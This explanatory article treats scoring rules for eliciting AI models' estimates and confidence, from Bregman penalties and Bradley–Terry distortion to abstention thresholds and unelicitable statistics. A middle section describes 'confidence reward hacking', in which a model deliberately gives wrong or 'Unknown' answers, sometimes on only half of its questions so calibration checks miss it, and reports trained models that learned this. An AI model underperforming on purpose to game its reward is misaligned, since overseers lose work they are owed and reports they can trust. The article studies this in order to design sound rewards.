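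The best report depends on how wide the tolerance is and whether it is measured in hours or as a ratio. If the grader accepts answers within 10 hours of the true time, the best report is 10.7 hours. Gneiting cites a proposal by Henderson, Jones and Stare to count a prediction of a patient's survival time as accurate if it is within a factor of two of the actual time. The belief for the 10-hour task is symmetric around its peak on a log scale, so the best report under this rule is the median, 10 hours, which earns credit 51% of the time.

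### Uneven penalties that elicit the mean

A penalty can treat over- and underestimates very differently without biasing the report. Take any strictly convex function φ and let the penalty be

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

This penalty is the gap, at the outcome y, between the curve φ and its tangent line at the report x. Mathematicians call such penalties Bregman functions. The average slope with respect to x is φ″(x)(x − E[Y]), which is zero at the mean for any φ. In 1971 Leonard Savage showed that, under mild conditions, every penalty that elicits the mean has this form. Squared error, with φ(y) = y², and its multiples are the only symmetric ones.

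Economists often score volatility forecasts with a Bregman penalty called QLIKE, y/x − log(y/x) − 1. If a job takes 20 hours, the penalty is 0.31 for a report of 10 and 0.07 for a report of 30, more than four times as large for the underestimate. The best report for the 10-hour task is still the mean, 16.5 hours. A linear penalty that weights underestimates four times as heavily as overestimates would raise it to 23.2 hours.

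*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) gives another example, the exponential Bregman penalty. Apart from a constant, it equals LINEX multiplied by exp(kx), so the two penalties have the same asymmetry for any given report. The extra factor penalizes all errors more heavily when the report is high, which cancels the incentive to report above the mean. To predict a bias, an overseer must therefore look at how the penalty changes with the report, as well as whether it penalizes low estimates more than high ones.

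All Bregman penalties have the same best report, but they can rank imperfect forecasters differently, as can different penalties for the same quantile. In Patton's comparison of US inflation forecasts, the Federal Reserve's staff rank first under squared error, a panel of professional forecasters second and a survey of consumers third. The order changes under Bregman penalties that are heavier for errors in one direction. He concludes that people who ask for forecasts should announce the exact penalty, not just the statistic.

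### Comparisons that distort accurate probabilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by how often they win comparisons. If developers use the same method to train a model's probabilities, the model can learn false probabilities even when the comparisons are truthful.

Suppose a repair takes either 5 or 15 hours, with equal chances, and never 10. After each repair, a judge compares two candidate durations and picks the one closer to the truth. Ten beats 5 when the repair takes 15 hours, and beats 15 when it takes 5, so it wins half of its comparisons with each. Five and 15 also beat each other half the time. Bradley–Terry training treats a candidate's chance of winning as its share of the pair's combined probability. Since all three pairs are evenly matched, the best fit gives 5, 10 and 15 hours a probability of one third each, even though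 the repair never takes 10.

A learner that knows how the judge decides can still work out from the comparisons that the repair never takes 10 hours. If it sometimes did, the 10-hour candidate would beat both rivals on those occasions, and its two win rates would add up to more than 100%. They add up to exactly 100%.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in a simulated robot task. A robot arm pushes a small cube towards a goal, past a protected object that it should not touch. Each push ends in one of 12 outcomes, defined by where the cube stops, whether anything touches the protected object and whether anything drops. Nine outcomes count as hazards. The result depends on friction, control delay and a small position error, none of which the model sees. The researchers ran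 all 80 combinations of these hidden factors for each layout and push, so they knew the exact frequency of every outcome.

They first trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on these frequencies. It predicted the probability of a hazard from a text description of a new layout, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. They then trained it further on comparisons in which a judge picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to what had happened. Because the model was already accurate, a good training method had almost nothing to correct.

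Bradley–Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produced. A control model trained on the same comparisons, but with a likelihood that included the judge's rule, put less than 1 point on such outcomes at the main training size of 64 comparisons per condition. The distortion therefore came from the objective, not the comparisons. More data did not reduce the shift, which was 33 points with 16 comparisons per condition and about 38 to 43 points with 64 or more.

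Before training, the researchers calculated the distribution that minimises the expected Bradley–Terry penalty. It placed 38 points of probability on outcomes that never occurred. With 1,024 comparisons per condition, the trained model differed from this prediction by 8 to 9 points, and from the true frequencies by more than 34. The prediction was also more accurate than simply flattening the original probabilities, so it was right about which outcomes would gain probability as well as how much they would gain overall. This is strong evidence that the model was approaching the best report under its penalty, though making the prediction requires knowing the true frequencies.

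The trained model still usually identified the most likely outcome, but its decisions got worse when they depended on the size of a probability. The researchers allowed a push if the predicted chance of a hazard was at most 23%, a threshold they had chosen for the original model. After Bradley–Terry training, the model wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Its decisions scored 3.2 points lower than the control's, on a scale where a certain success scores 100 and a certain hazard scores −300. On conditions it had not trained on, the gap was 1.3 to 1.8 points.

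Raising the threshold to between 42% and 46% removed the loss, but choosing that threshold required the true frequencies that comparisons were supposed to replace. When the researchers made hazards count three times as much, the distorted model did better than the control at the main training budget because its exaggerated risks happened to work as a safety margin.

Part of the loss came from four of the 12 outcomes, which were physically impossible because they combined a drop below the table with a final position on it. All four counted as hazards. When the researchers removed them and retrained, the model still put about 29 points more probability than the control on outcomes that never occurred. The average loss under the fixed threshold shrank to 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero across six repetitions, although the model remained slightly worse at choosing between pushes.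 The evidence is therefore much stronger for the shift in probabilities than for any practical harm from it.

The experiment used one small model, one judge and one simulated task described in text. Shi and colleagues did not test the usual form of direct preference optimisation, which compares the trained model with a reference copy. They also did not test a control that had to estimate the judge's rule. The optimum they calculated depends only on the true frequencies, the choice of candidates and the judge. A larger model trained the same way would therefore have the same target, but it might not get as close to it.

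## What happens when the question is whether an event will occur?

Overseers often want the probability of an event, such as a software change causing an outage or a model's answer being right. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The model's belief is then a single probability p, which is also the mean of the outcome, while every quantile is 0 or 1 (apart from ties). Squared error is minimized by reporting the mean, which is p, but a lopsided linear penalty is minimized by reporting a quantile, so the model reports 0 or 1 instead of p.

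### False certainty

Suppose a model reports a probability x that a change will cause an outage. If the outage happens, the grader charges a times the shortfall, 1 − x. If it doesn't, the grader charges b times x. The expected penalty is

ap(1 − x) + b(1 − p)x = ap + [b(1 − p) − ap]x.

The expected penalty is a straight line in x, so it is lowest at one end of the range. The best report is 1 if p is above b/(a + b) and 0 if p is below it. If the penalty for a missed warning is nine times the penalty for a false alarm, the model should report 1 whenever it assigns the event a probability above 10%.

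If a change has a 12% chance of causing an outage, an honest report of 12% has an expected penalty of 1.056, while a report of 100% has an expected penalty of 0.88. Making the penalties equal only moves the threshold to 50%, so a model that believes the chance is 51% should still report 100%.

These reports can still lead to good decisions. If the only choice is whether to hold a change back, and a missed outage is really nine times as bad as a needless delay, it is correct to hold back every change with more than a 10% chance of causing an outage. But the reports mislead anyone who reads them as probabilities. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 changes and has calibrated beliefs: 2% for 700 of them, 12% for 250 and 60% for 50. It reports 100% for the 300 changes above 10%, but only 60 of those cause outages. A second team, which is more concerned about delays and wants to hold back only changes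 above 50%, cannot tell from the reports which 50 those are.

### Weighted scores

A log or squared penalty keeps more of the belief. Suppose the grader charges −log(x) if the event happens and −log(1 − x) if it doesn't, then multiplies the first charge by w to discourage missed warnings. Setting the slope of the expected penalty to zero gives wp/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), so

best report = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

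Squared penalties, w(1 − x)² if the event occurs and x² if it doesn't, have the same best report, wp/(wp + 1 − p). Both results follow from Gneiting's rule for outcome weights, because this report is the mean of the tilted belief. The weight multiplies the odds by w. A belief of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, so a weight of 9 makes the odds even and the best report 50%.

| Belief | Best report, linear penalty (9:1) | Best report, log or squared penalty (w = 9) |
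|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 8% |
| 5% | 0% | 32% |
| 10% | any | 50% |
| 30% | 100% | 79% |
| 50% | 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% | 99% |

The weighted reports exaggerate the risk but keep events in the right order, and an overseer who knows w can undo the exaggeration:

p = x/(x + w(1 − x)).

Recovering the belief from the report is less precise when the report is high. With w = 9, a report of 98% corresponds to a belief of 84% and a report of 99% to one of 92%, so rounding reports to whole percentages can shift the recovered belief by several points. The same rounding has little effect when the report is low.

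A user who doesn't know about the weight may adjust for missed events twice. The weighted report passes 50% exactly when the model's belief passes 10%, so acting on reports above 50% already treats a missed event as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the user instead acts on reports above 10%, which would be the right threshold if the report were a true probability, she will act on beliefs as low as 1.2%.

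Repeating examples in the training data also weights them. Because outages are rare, a trainer might include each one nine times so that the model sees enough of them. The average penalty then counts every outage nine times, so the best report shifts just as it would with a ninefold weight in the penalty.

### Answering or abstaining

A model often answers a question or says "I don't know" without giving a probability, and the scoring determines when an answer is worth the risk. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025) compares language models to students who guess on hard exam questions. The latest version of the work, published in *Nature* in April 2026, sets out a scoring rule with an adjustable threshold t. One form of the rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

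If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below t, so the model should answer when p is above t and abstain when it is below. A fixed penalty of L for errors implies a threshold of L/(1 + L), so penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

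The *Nature* version mainly uses an equivalent form, which gives 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. Kalai and colleagues chose it because it makes the incentive easier to understand. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the first form. As He and colleagues point out, multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number also leaves the threshold unchanged, though it can affect training stability.

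Penalising wrong answers is an old idea in exams, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They add the open rubric and propose applying it to existing benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests. Only one of the ten popular evaluations they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. Under ordinary accuracy scoring the threshold is zero, so a guess always scores at least as well as an abstention. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

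One experiment tested whether open rubrics change which models look better. It applied a simple error-reducing technique to four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the technique lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Gemini's falling from 71% to 61%. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 for errors, it raised all four scores, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55. Whether a developer would adopt the technique therefore depends on which scoring they follow.

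At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the technique, so a model that always abstained would have beaten them. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. The scores show that the models answered too often, but not why. A model may have overestimated the probability that its answers were right, or it may have estimated that probability accurately but applied too low a threshold for answering.

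This ambiguity arises because each response reveals only whether the model's belief seems to be above or below t. At a threshold of 75%, a model that follows the rule answers the same way whether its belief is 76% or 99%, and abstains the same way whether it is 74% or 2%. Even a model that has learned to follow stated thresholds, like He and colleagues' model, reveals no more than this in a single response.

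If a model is calibrated and answers only when its belief is above the threshold, its accuracy on the questions it answers equals its average belief on them. That accuracy can't be lower than the threshold but may be much higher. For example, suppose the model has beliefs of 30%, 80% and 98% for three equally common types of question. At a threshold of 75%, it answers the last two types and is right 89% of the time.

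### From one threshold to all of them

Asking at several thresholds narrows down the model's belief. A model that answers at 75% and abstains at 90% presumably has a belief between the two. A grader can also ask just once for an answer and a confidence c, then score the pair as if the model had answered at every threshold below c and abstained at every threshold above it.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study rewards of this kind. Let v(t) be the weight that the grader gives to threshold t. Adding up the rewards over all thresholds below c gives

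reward if right: f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ v(t) dt

reward if wrong: g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ v(t) × t/(1 − t) dt.

Raising c slightly means answering at one more threshold, which changes the expected reward at the rate v(c)(p − c)/(1 − c). This rate is positive while c is below p and negative once c is above it, so the best report is the true probability, whatever positive weights the grader chooses. This property makes the score a proper scoring rule. Tan and colleagues note that Shuford, Albert and Massengill derived almost the same formulas in 1966.

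The weights determine how much each kind of misstatement lowers the expected score. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Claiming 90% makes the model answer at thresholds between 70% and 90%, where it loses points on average, while claiming 50% makes it abstain at thresholds between 50% and 70%, where answering would gain points on average. If all thresholds have equal weight, the overstatement loses 0.130 and the understatement 0.047, because wrong answers carry heavy penalties at high thresholds (9 points at 90%). If the weight is 2(1 − t), which favours low thresholds, the rewards become 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the claimed confidence. Both misstatements then lose 0.040, the square of the 0.2 error.

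As with QLIKE and the mean, a grader can therefore penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence without changing the best report. The asymmetry in such a proper scoring rule affects only a model that cannot state its belief exactly, perhaps because it is too small or its training stopped early. Weighting the penalty by outcome, by contrast, makes even a perfectly trained model report a distorted probability.

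The grader can also choose the weights to suit a decision. If users act only when confidence exceeds 90%, she can put most of the weight near 90%. She would then penalize confusing 85% with 95% far more than confusing 20% with 30%, since the second mistake would rarely change what anyone did.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change whether it rains, a model that states its confidence in an answer also produces that answer. It can therefore make a low stated confidence accurate by answering badly, which Tan and colleagues call "confidence reward hacking".

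The Brier score, which is the squared score for probabilities, can reward a model more for failing deliberately than for trying honestly. If the model reports probability c that its answer is right, its reward is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If its best answer has probability p of being right and it reports p honestly, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.09 for p = 90% and −0.25 for p = 50%. If it instead writes nonsense and reports 0%, it gets 0, which is a higher reward whenever the model is not certain of its best answer.

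A model can also increase its expected reward by deliberately failing only some of the time. Suppose a model can be right 60% of the time but writes nonsense for a random half of its answers. It is then right 30% of the time, and its expected reward for reporting 30% is −0.21, compared with −0.24 for trying its best and reporting 60%. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so a calibration test would not detect the sabotage.

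Tan and colleagues ask for a reward pair under which the model does best by trying hard and reporting its confidence honestly. They prove that a smooth pair f and g meets this standard, with ties allowed, exactly when three conditions hold:

- At every confidence c, c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0. If the chance of being right is c, a small increase in confidence gains as much on average from right answers as it loses from wrong ones.
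- The reward for a right answer never falls as confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer never rises.
- As confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions make honesty an optimal report, and the third removes the incentive to fail. The expected reward for honest effort is p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p). Under the first condition, this changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), so greater ability raises the expected reward as long as right answers are rewarded more than wrong ones. Under the second condition, f(p) − g(p) never decreases as confidence rises, so it is enough to check it at zero confidence. Under the pure Brier score, a right answer with confidence near zero receives −1 and a wrong one receives 0, so the third condition is badly violated.

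If f is strictly increasing and g is strictly decreasing, the honest report is the only best one. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one meets the three conditions, but it doesn't depend on the stated confidence. Tan and colleagues also prove that every pair f and g meeting the conditions is an average over abstention thresholds, plus one constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong answers.

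Adding a reward for correctness fixes the Brier score if the reward is large enough. The Brier-k rewards give 1 − k(1 − c)² for a right answer and −kc² for a wrong one, and they meet the conditions only when k is at most 1. Brier-1 is the pair that came from the weight 2(1 − t). Damani and colleagues introduced it for the RLCR training method. Under Brier-2, honest effort has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so giving up has a higher expected reward on any question that the model would probably get wrong. Under Log-1, which adds a correctness reward of 1 to the log score, the same happens when p is below about 65%.

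Some developers might welcome this, since Brier-2 in effect lets the model abstain, with a 50% threshold. Tan and colleagues show how to build such a threshold on purpose, for uses where speculation could spread falsehoods. But a developer who wants the model's best efforts may choose such a reward by accident.

### Does training find the loophole?

Tan and colleagues trained three small language models to give an answer and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100. Most of their results are for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of math problems. HotpotQA tests reading by giving the model ten sources, two of which are relevant. In a modified version, the researchers removed two sources from each question. The easy questions kept both relevant sources, the medium ones lost one and the hard ones lost both.

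The table shows Qwen 2.5's accuracy after training with each reward, in per cent.

| Reward | Giving up pays when p is below | BigMath | DeepMath | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 67.4 | 42.4 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier-1 | never | 66.8 | 40.6 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Brier-2 | 50% | 67.1 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Log-1 | 65% | 63.4 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
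| Brier score alone | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log score alone | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The pure scores reduced accuracy everywhere, as the theory predicts. On modified HotpotQA, Brier-2 cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with a model giving up mainly when its estimated chance of being correct is low. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Log-1, which makes giving up the better strategy on more questions, reduced accuracy further.

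On BigMath, though, Brier-2 did almost no harm. Even on the hardest third of the questions, accuracy was 31.9%, compared with 32.3% for a model trained on correctness alone, although giving up should have scored better than trying on many of them. On DeepMath the damage was worse than predicted, with accuracy falling to zero even on easy questions that the correctness-only model answered correctly 53% of the time. Qwen 2.5 started at only 16% accuracy on DeepMath, so giving up may have scored better on nearly every question early in training, and the model may then have kept doing it. But it also started low on BigMath, at 25%, and did not learn to give up there. Tan and colleagues do not settle when training leads a model to exploit the loophole.

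Scaling down the log score gives stronger evidence that the incentive is responsible. When the researchers multiplied the log part of Log-1 by about 0.19, giving up was no longer advantageous at any confidence the model could state, and accuracy on DeepMath was 43.3% instead of zero. The pattern also appeared, less strongly, in a second model, Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters. On modified HotpotQA, its overall accuracy was 43.7% with correctness alone, 37.0% with Brier-2 and 1.0% with the pure Brier score.

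### Leaning towards over- or underconfidence

Tan and colleagues also tested a spectrum of rewards that give no incentive to fail but penalise over- and underconfidence unequally. The spectrum starts with correctness alone, which doesn't penalise misstated confidence at all. The Overconfidence-k rewards come next, and they penalise overstating confidence less than understating it by the same amount. Brier-1, which is symmetric, is in the middle. The Underconfidence-k rewards follow it, and the "Brier-log hybrid", which weights all thresholds equally, is at the far end. In both the Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k rewards, a larger k means a greater asymmetry.

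The table's two cost columns show the values these reward formulas give for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher average confidence was than accuracy after training, so a positive number means overconfidence.

| Reward | Cost of claiming 90% | Cost of claiming 50% | Qwen 2.5, BigMath | Qwen 3, modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
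| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | +31.7 | +37.7 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | +18.3 | +33.3 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | +3.8 | +21.0 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.028 | 0.033 | +1.5 | +14.0 |
| Brier-1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | +2.4 | +15.2 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.056 | 0.046 | +1.9 | +14.0 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −4.2 | +16.3 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | +0.5 | +17.7 |

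Tan and colleagues conclude that rewards nearer the overconfident end tend to produce more overconfident models. The top half of the table supports this, but the asymmetry may not be the cause. Overconfidence-1000's penalty for claiming 90% is only a tenth of Brier-1's, and its penalty for claiming 50% is also small, so training with it only weakly corrects a model's confidence in either direction. Since these models were heavily overconfident before training, a weak correction would leave them overconfident even if the penalty were symmetric.

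The order is much less regular among the stronger penalties. Underconfidence-4 made Qwen 2.5 underconfident on BigMath, but the hybrid didn't, even though it is further along the spectrum. Qwen 3 was more overconfident with the hybrid than with Brier-1. On the original HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 remained about 11 points overconfident under both Underconfidence-4 and the hybrid. An overseer who chose one of these rewards to get cautious confidence statements could still get overconfident ones.

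Large errors also cancel out in the averages. After training with Brier-1, Qwen 2.5's confidence on BigMath was only 2.4 points too high overall. On the easiest third of the questions, it was right 95% of the time and its average confidence was 86%, while on the hardest third it was right 31% of the time and its average confidence was 50%. Underconfidence-4 reduced the gap on hard questions from 19 points to 11 but slightly widened the gap on easy ones. This might suit an overseer who worries most about overconfidence on hard questions.

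Training the model's confidence made it more informative. When the reward covered only correctness, a right answer had only a 53% chance of receiving higher confidence than a wrong one (counting ties as half). That chance rose to 82% with Brier-1 and 85% with the hybrid. Accuracy on BigMath was nearly the same under all eight rewards, between 66.7% and 67.7%.

On DeepMath, however, the hybrid reduced Qwen 2.5's accuracy to 26%, compared with 42% for correctness alone, even though it never rewards a wrong answer. One possible reason is that it gives very little reward for improvement on hard questions. If the model reports its confidence honestly, raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% increases the expected reward by 0.10 under correctness alone, by 0.03 under Brier-1 and by 0.016 under the hybrid. The proof guarantees that greater ability increases the expected reward, but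 not that the increase is large enough to affect training.

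## Which statistics can no penalty elicit?

Besides an estimate or a probability, an overseer may want to know how unsure a model is, how bad a failure would be, or what the worst case is. The natural measures are, in order, the variance of the model's belief, the average of its worst outcomes, and its largest possible outcome. No penalty elicits any of these, because under every penalty there are beliefs for which some wrong number scores at least as well as the right one. A penalty can elicit either of the first two if the model also reports a second number.

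### The mixture test

Suppose a penalty S elicits some statistic, and two beliefs P and Q share the same value of it, t. A model that doesn't know which of the two beliefs applies, and gives Q a probability of λ, holds a mixture of them. Its expected penalty for a report x is

(1 − λ) × E_P[S(x, Y)] + λ × E_Q[S(x, Y)].

Any report other than t makes both terms larger, so t is also the unique best report for the mixture. Since S elicits the statistic, the statistic's value for the mixture must be t.

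Osband proved in 1985 that every elicitable statistic has "convex level sets". A level set contains all the beliefs that share one value of the statistic, and it is convex if every mixture of those beliefs has that value too. Quantiles have this property. If two beliefs both give a 90% chance that a task takes 36 hours or less, so does any mixture of them. A statistic is not elicitable if two beliefs share a value and some mixture of them doesn't.

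### "How unsure are you?"

A belief that is certain of 0 and a belief that is certain of 1 both have a variance of 0, but their even mixture has a variance of 1/4, so no penalty elicits the variance. The same two beliefs rule out the standard deviation, the entropy and the distance between the 10% and 90% quantiles, since each is zero for both certain beliefs and positive for the mixture.

Confidence in a yes-or-no answer has the same problem if the model doesn't also give the answer. A model that gives an outage a 10% chance and one that gives it a 90% chance are both 90% confident in the likelier answer, but an even mixture of their beliefs is only 50% confident. The rewards for stated confidence in the previous section avoid this because the model reports both an answer and its chance of being right. Under Brier-1, stating the true probability p of an answer gives an average reward of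 p², so the model maximizes its reward by reporting the likeliest answer and its true probability.

A trainer can obtain the variance in a similar way, by asking for a mean m and a second number s, then scoring s against the square of the outcome:

(m − y)² + (s − y²)².

The best reports are the mean of the outcome, m, and the mean of its square, s, and the variance is s − m². For the 10-hour task, m is 16.5 and s is 739, so the variance is 467 and the standard deviation is 21.6 hours. Gneiting shows that a one-to-one function of an elicitable report is also elicitable. The trainer can therefore ask directly for the mean and the variance v, and substitute v + m² for s in the formula.

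A more obvious design would ask for an estimate m and its expected squared error v, then score v against the squared error that actually occurs:

(m − y)² + (v − (m − y)²)².

The model can lower this penalty by distorting its estimate. Suppose a fault has a 10% chance of delaying a job by 10 hours and otherwise causes no delay. The mean delay is 1 hour, but reporting 4.9 hours for m minimizes the expected penalty. The error is then easy to predict because it is about 5 hours whether or not the job is delayed.

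*Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) describes how to elicit the variance with a single report by scoring the report against two independent outcomes. This works because half the squared difference between two independent draws from a belief averages to the variance. If the belief gives 0 and 1 equal probability, the draws differ half the time, so the average is 1/4, which is the correct variance.

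Such draws may be hard to arrange for a model's belief about one job. If a repair takes 2 hours or 30 depending on a fault the model can't see, repeating the same repair gives the same time twice. The two outcomes would suggest no uncertainty, although the model is very unsure.

### "How bad is it if it goes wrong?"

Expected shortfall, also called conditional value-at-risk, is the average of the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. The Basel Accords, a set of international banking rules, adopted it in place of quantiles to calculate how much capital banks need to cover market losses, as Noarov and Roth (2023) note in *The Scope of Multicalibration*.

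Expected shortfall, here the average harm over the worst half of outcomes, fails the test because two beliefs can share a value that their mixture does not. For example, one software change is certain to cause 2 units of harm, and another has a three-quarters chance of causing none and a one-quarter chance of causing 4. The worst half of the second change's outcomes is split equally between 0 and 4, so both changes have an expected shortfall of 2. An even mixture of the two beliefs has a one-eighth chance of 4 units and a one-half chance of 2. Its worst half is one quarter 4s and three quarters 2s, which average 2.5.

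Expected shortfall is one of the distortion risk measures, a large family of statistics that weight outcomes by rank. Noarov and Roth point out that means and quantiles are essentially the only members of this family that pass the mixture test, so weighting the bad cases differently would not help much.

No penalty can elicit the variance or the expected shortfall, and the reason is the same for both. Each is the lowest expected value of some penalty, which Noarov and Roth call a Bayes risk. The variance is the lowest expected squared error. To get the expected shortfall of the worst 10%, let C(q, y) be the outcome y plus the nine-to-one linear penalty on a report q. Adding the outcome doesn't change the best report, which is still the 90% quantile. For the 10-hour task, the lowest expected value of C is the mean outcome of 16.5 hours plus an expected penalty of 47.7. The total, 64.2 hours,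 is the average length of the longest tenth of jobs.

Two beliefs can have the same Bayes risk but different best reports. No single report is best for both, so a model that holds a mixture of them must expect a higher penalty than it would under either belief alone. The Bayes risk therefore fails the mixture test, so a trainer can't elicit a truthful answer to "how large a penalty do you expect?" without also asking for the estimate.

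Asking for the quantile and the expected shortfall together does work, as Fissler and Ziegel (2015) proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, under mild conditions. Ziegel gives a family of suitable penalties. When outcomes are always positive, one of them is

log(e) + C(q, y)/e,

where q is the reported quantile and e the reported expected shortfall. For any q, the best e is the expected value of C. The expected penalty is then log(E[C]) + 1, which is lowest when q is the quantile.

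For the 10-hour task, the best pair is a quantile of 36.0 hours and an average of 64.2 hours for the worst jobs. The overseer could not learn that average from the quantile alone.

One extra number is enough if the overseer can define "going wrong" in advance. She might ask, "If this job takes more than 36 hours, how long will it take?" and score the answer by squared error only when the job takes more than 36 hours. By Gneiting's rule for outcome weights, the best report is the mean length of those jobs, again 64.2 hours. A penalty can elicit this mean because the 36-hour limit is the same for every belief, whereas the cutoff for the worst 10% depends on the belief.

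### "What is the worst case?"

If two beliefs both have a worst case of 30 hours, so does every mixture of them. The worst case therefore passes the mixture test, but no penalty can elicit it.

No penalty can elicit the worst case a model considers possible. To do so, it would have to score a report of 2 hours better than a report of 30, say by 1 point, when the model is certain a repair will take 2 hours. If the repair takes 30 hours, a report of 30 might score better by 1,000 points. Now suppose the model gives the 30-hour repair a chance of one in 10,000 and otherwise expects 2 hours. Its worst case is 30 hours, but it should still report 2, because reporting 30 would gain it 0.1 points on average and lose it almost 1. A larger penalty for missing the long repair would lower the chance at which the model should switch to 30, but never to zero.

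In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that no penalty can elicit a statistic whose value for a mixture of two beliefs is the larger of its values for each, unless the statistic is the same for all beliefs. One example is the extreme value index, which describes how heavy a distribution's tail is. They also show that, under mild conditions, no finite list of reports is enough to recover such a statistic. Scoring a whole distribution doesn't solve the problem either, because two beliefs with very different tails can have arbitrarily close expected scores.

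The worst case for the 10-hour task is infinite, because the lognormal belief has no upper bound. An overseer can instead ask for a quantile, choosing how rare a case it should describe. A 99-to-1 linear penalty elicits the 99th percentile, 102 hours, and a 999-to-1 penalty elicits the 99.9th, 220 hours. She could also choose a threshold, such as 100 hours, and ask for the probability that the task will take longer.

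The mixture test is thus necessary but not always sufficient. In 2009, Gneiting listed whether passing the test implies elicitability as an open question. Noarov and Roth describe a partial answer that Steinwart and colleagues published in 2014. It covers statistics that change continuously with the belief and that a small change in belief can always raise or lower. For beliefs with bounded probability densities, such a statistic is elicitable if and only if it passes the mixture test. The theorem doesn't cover the worst case because the worst case isn't continuous. A tiny chance of a 30-hour repair raises it from 2 hours to 30.

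### "What is most likely?"

The mode of a continuous outcome also passes the mixture test, because if two densities peak at the same point, their mixture peaks there too. Gneiting did not know in 2009 whether the mode was elicitable, and Heinrich proved in 2014 that it isn't.

The mode is difficult to elicit because it depends on the height of the density, while expected penalties depend on probability. Suppose the belief for the 10-hour task changes to include a 0.1% chance that a timer stops the job within one second of 30 hours. That interval is so short that the density there is about 27 times its old peak. The mode jumps from 3.7 to 30 hours, but the expected penalties barely change. If the spike is thin enough, any penalty that favoured 3.7 hours before the change would still favour it afterwards.

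When the set of possible answers is finite, each answer has its own probability, and ordinary accuracy scoring elicits the most likely one. The definition has to accept either answer in a tie, because the expected penalties for two answers must be equal at some point as the belief shifts gradually from favouring one to favouring the other. But not every choice from a fixed list is elicitable. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) notes that when the outcomes and permitted reports are both finite, passing the mixture test still doesn't guarantee that a suitable penalty exists.

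An overseer might also ask for the shortest range with at least an 80% chance of containing the true time, which for the 10-hour task is 0.6 to 23.4 hours. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) proves that no penalty elicits this range for the kinds of beliefs that matter in practice. The 80% is a strict requirement, and lengths are compared only among ranges that meet it, whereas under an expected penalty a slightly shorter range can make up for slightly lower coverage. Nor does any penalty elicit a range with an 80% chance when the range need not be the shortest.

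The range between the 10% and 90% quantiles is elicitable because it is a pair of quantiles. The usual penalty, named after Robert Winkler, is the width of the range plus ten times any distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The best report for the 10-hour task is 2.8 to 36.0 hours. This is about 10 hours wider than the shortest range, but it leaves out 10% of the probability at each end. The shortest range leaves out almost nothing at the bottom and nearly 20% at the top, so a manager who planned with it would be more exposed to overruns.

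If the overseer fixes the width of the range instead of its probability, a penalty can elicit the most likely range of that width, such as the two-hour window around 3.8 hours. Brehmer and Gneiting show that only the all-or-nothing tolerance penalty does this, apart from variants that rank reports the same way.

### How many numbers does a statistic take?

*Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) defines the elicitation complexity of a statistic as the smallest number of reports that a penalty can elicit together and that are enough to calculate the statistic. The mean has a complexity of one, while variance and expected shortfall have a complexity of two. A penalty can elicit the average of the outcomes between two quantiles if it also elicits both quantiles, for a total of three reports.

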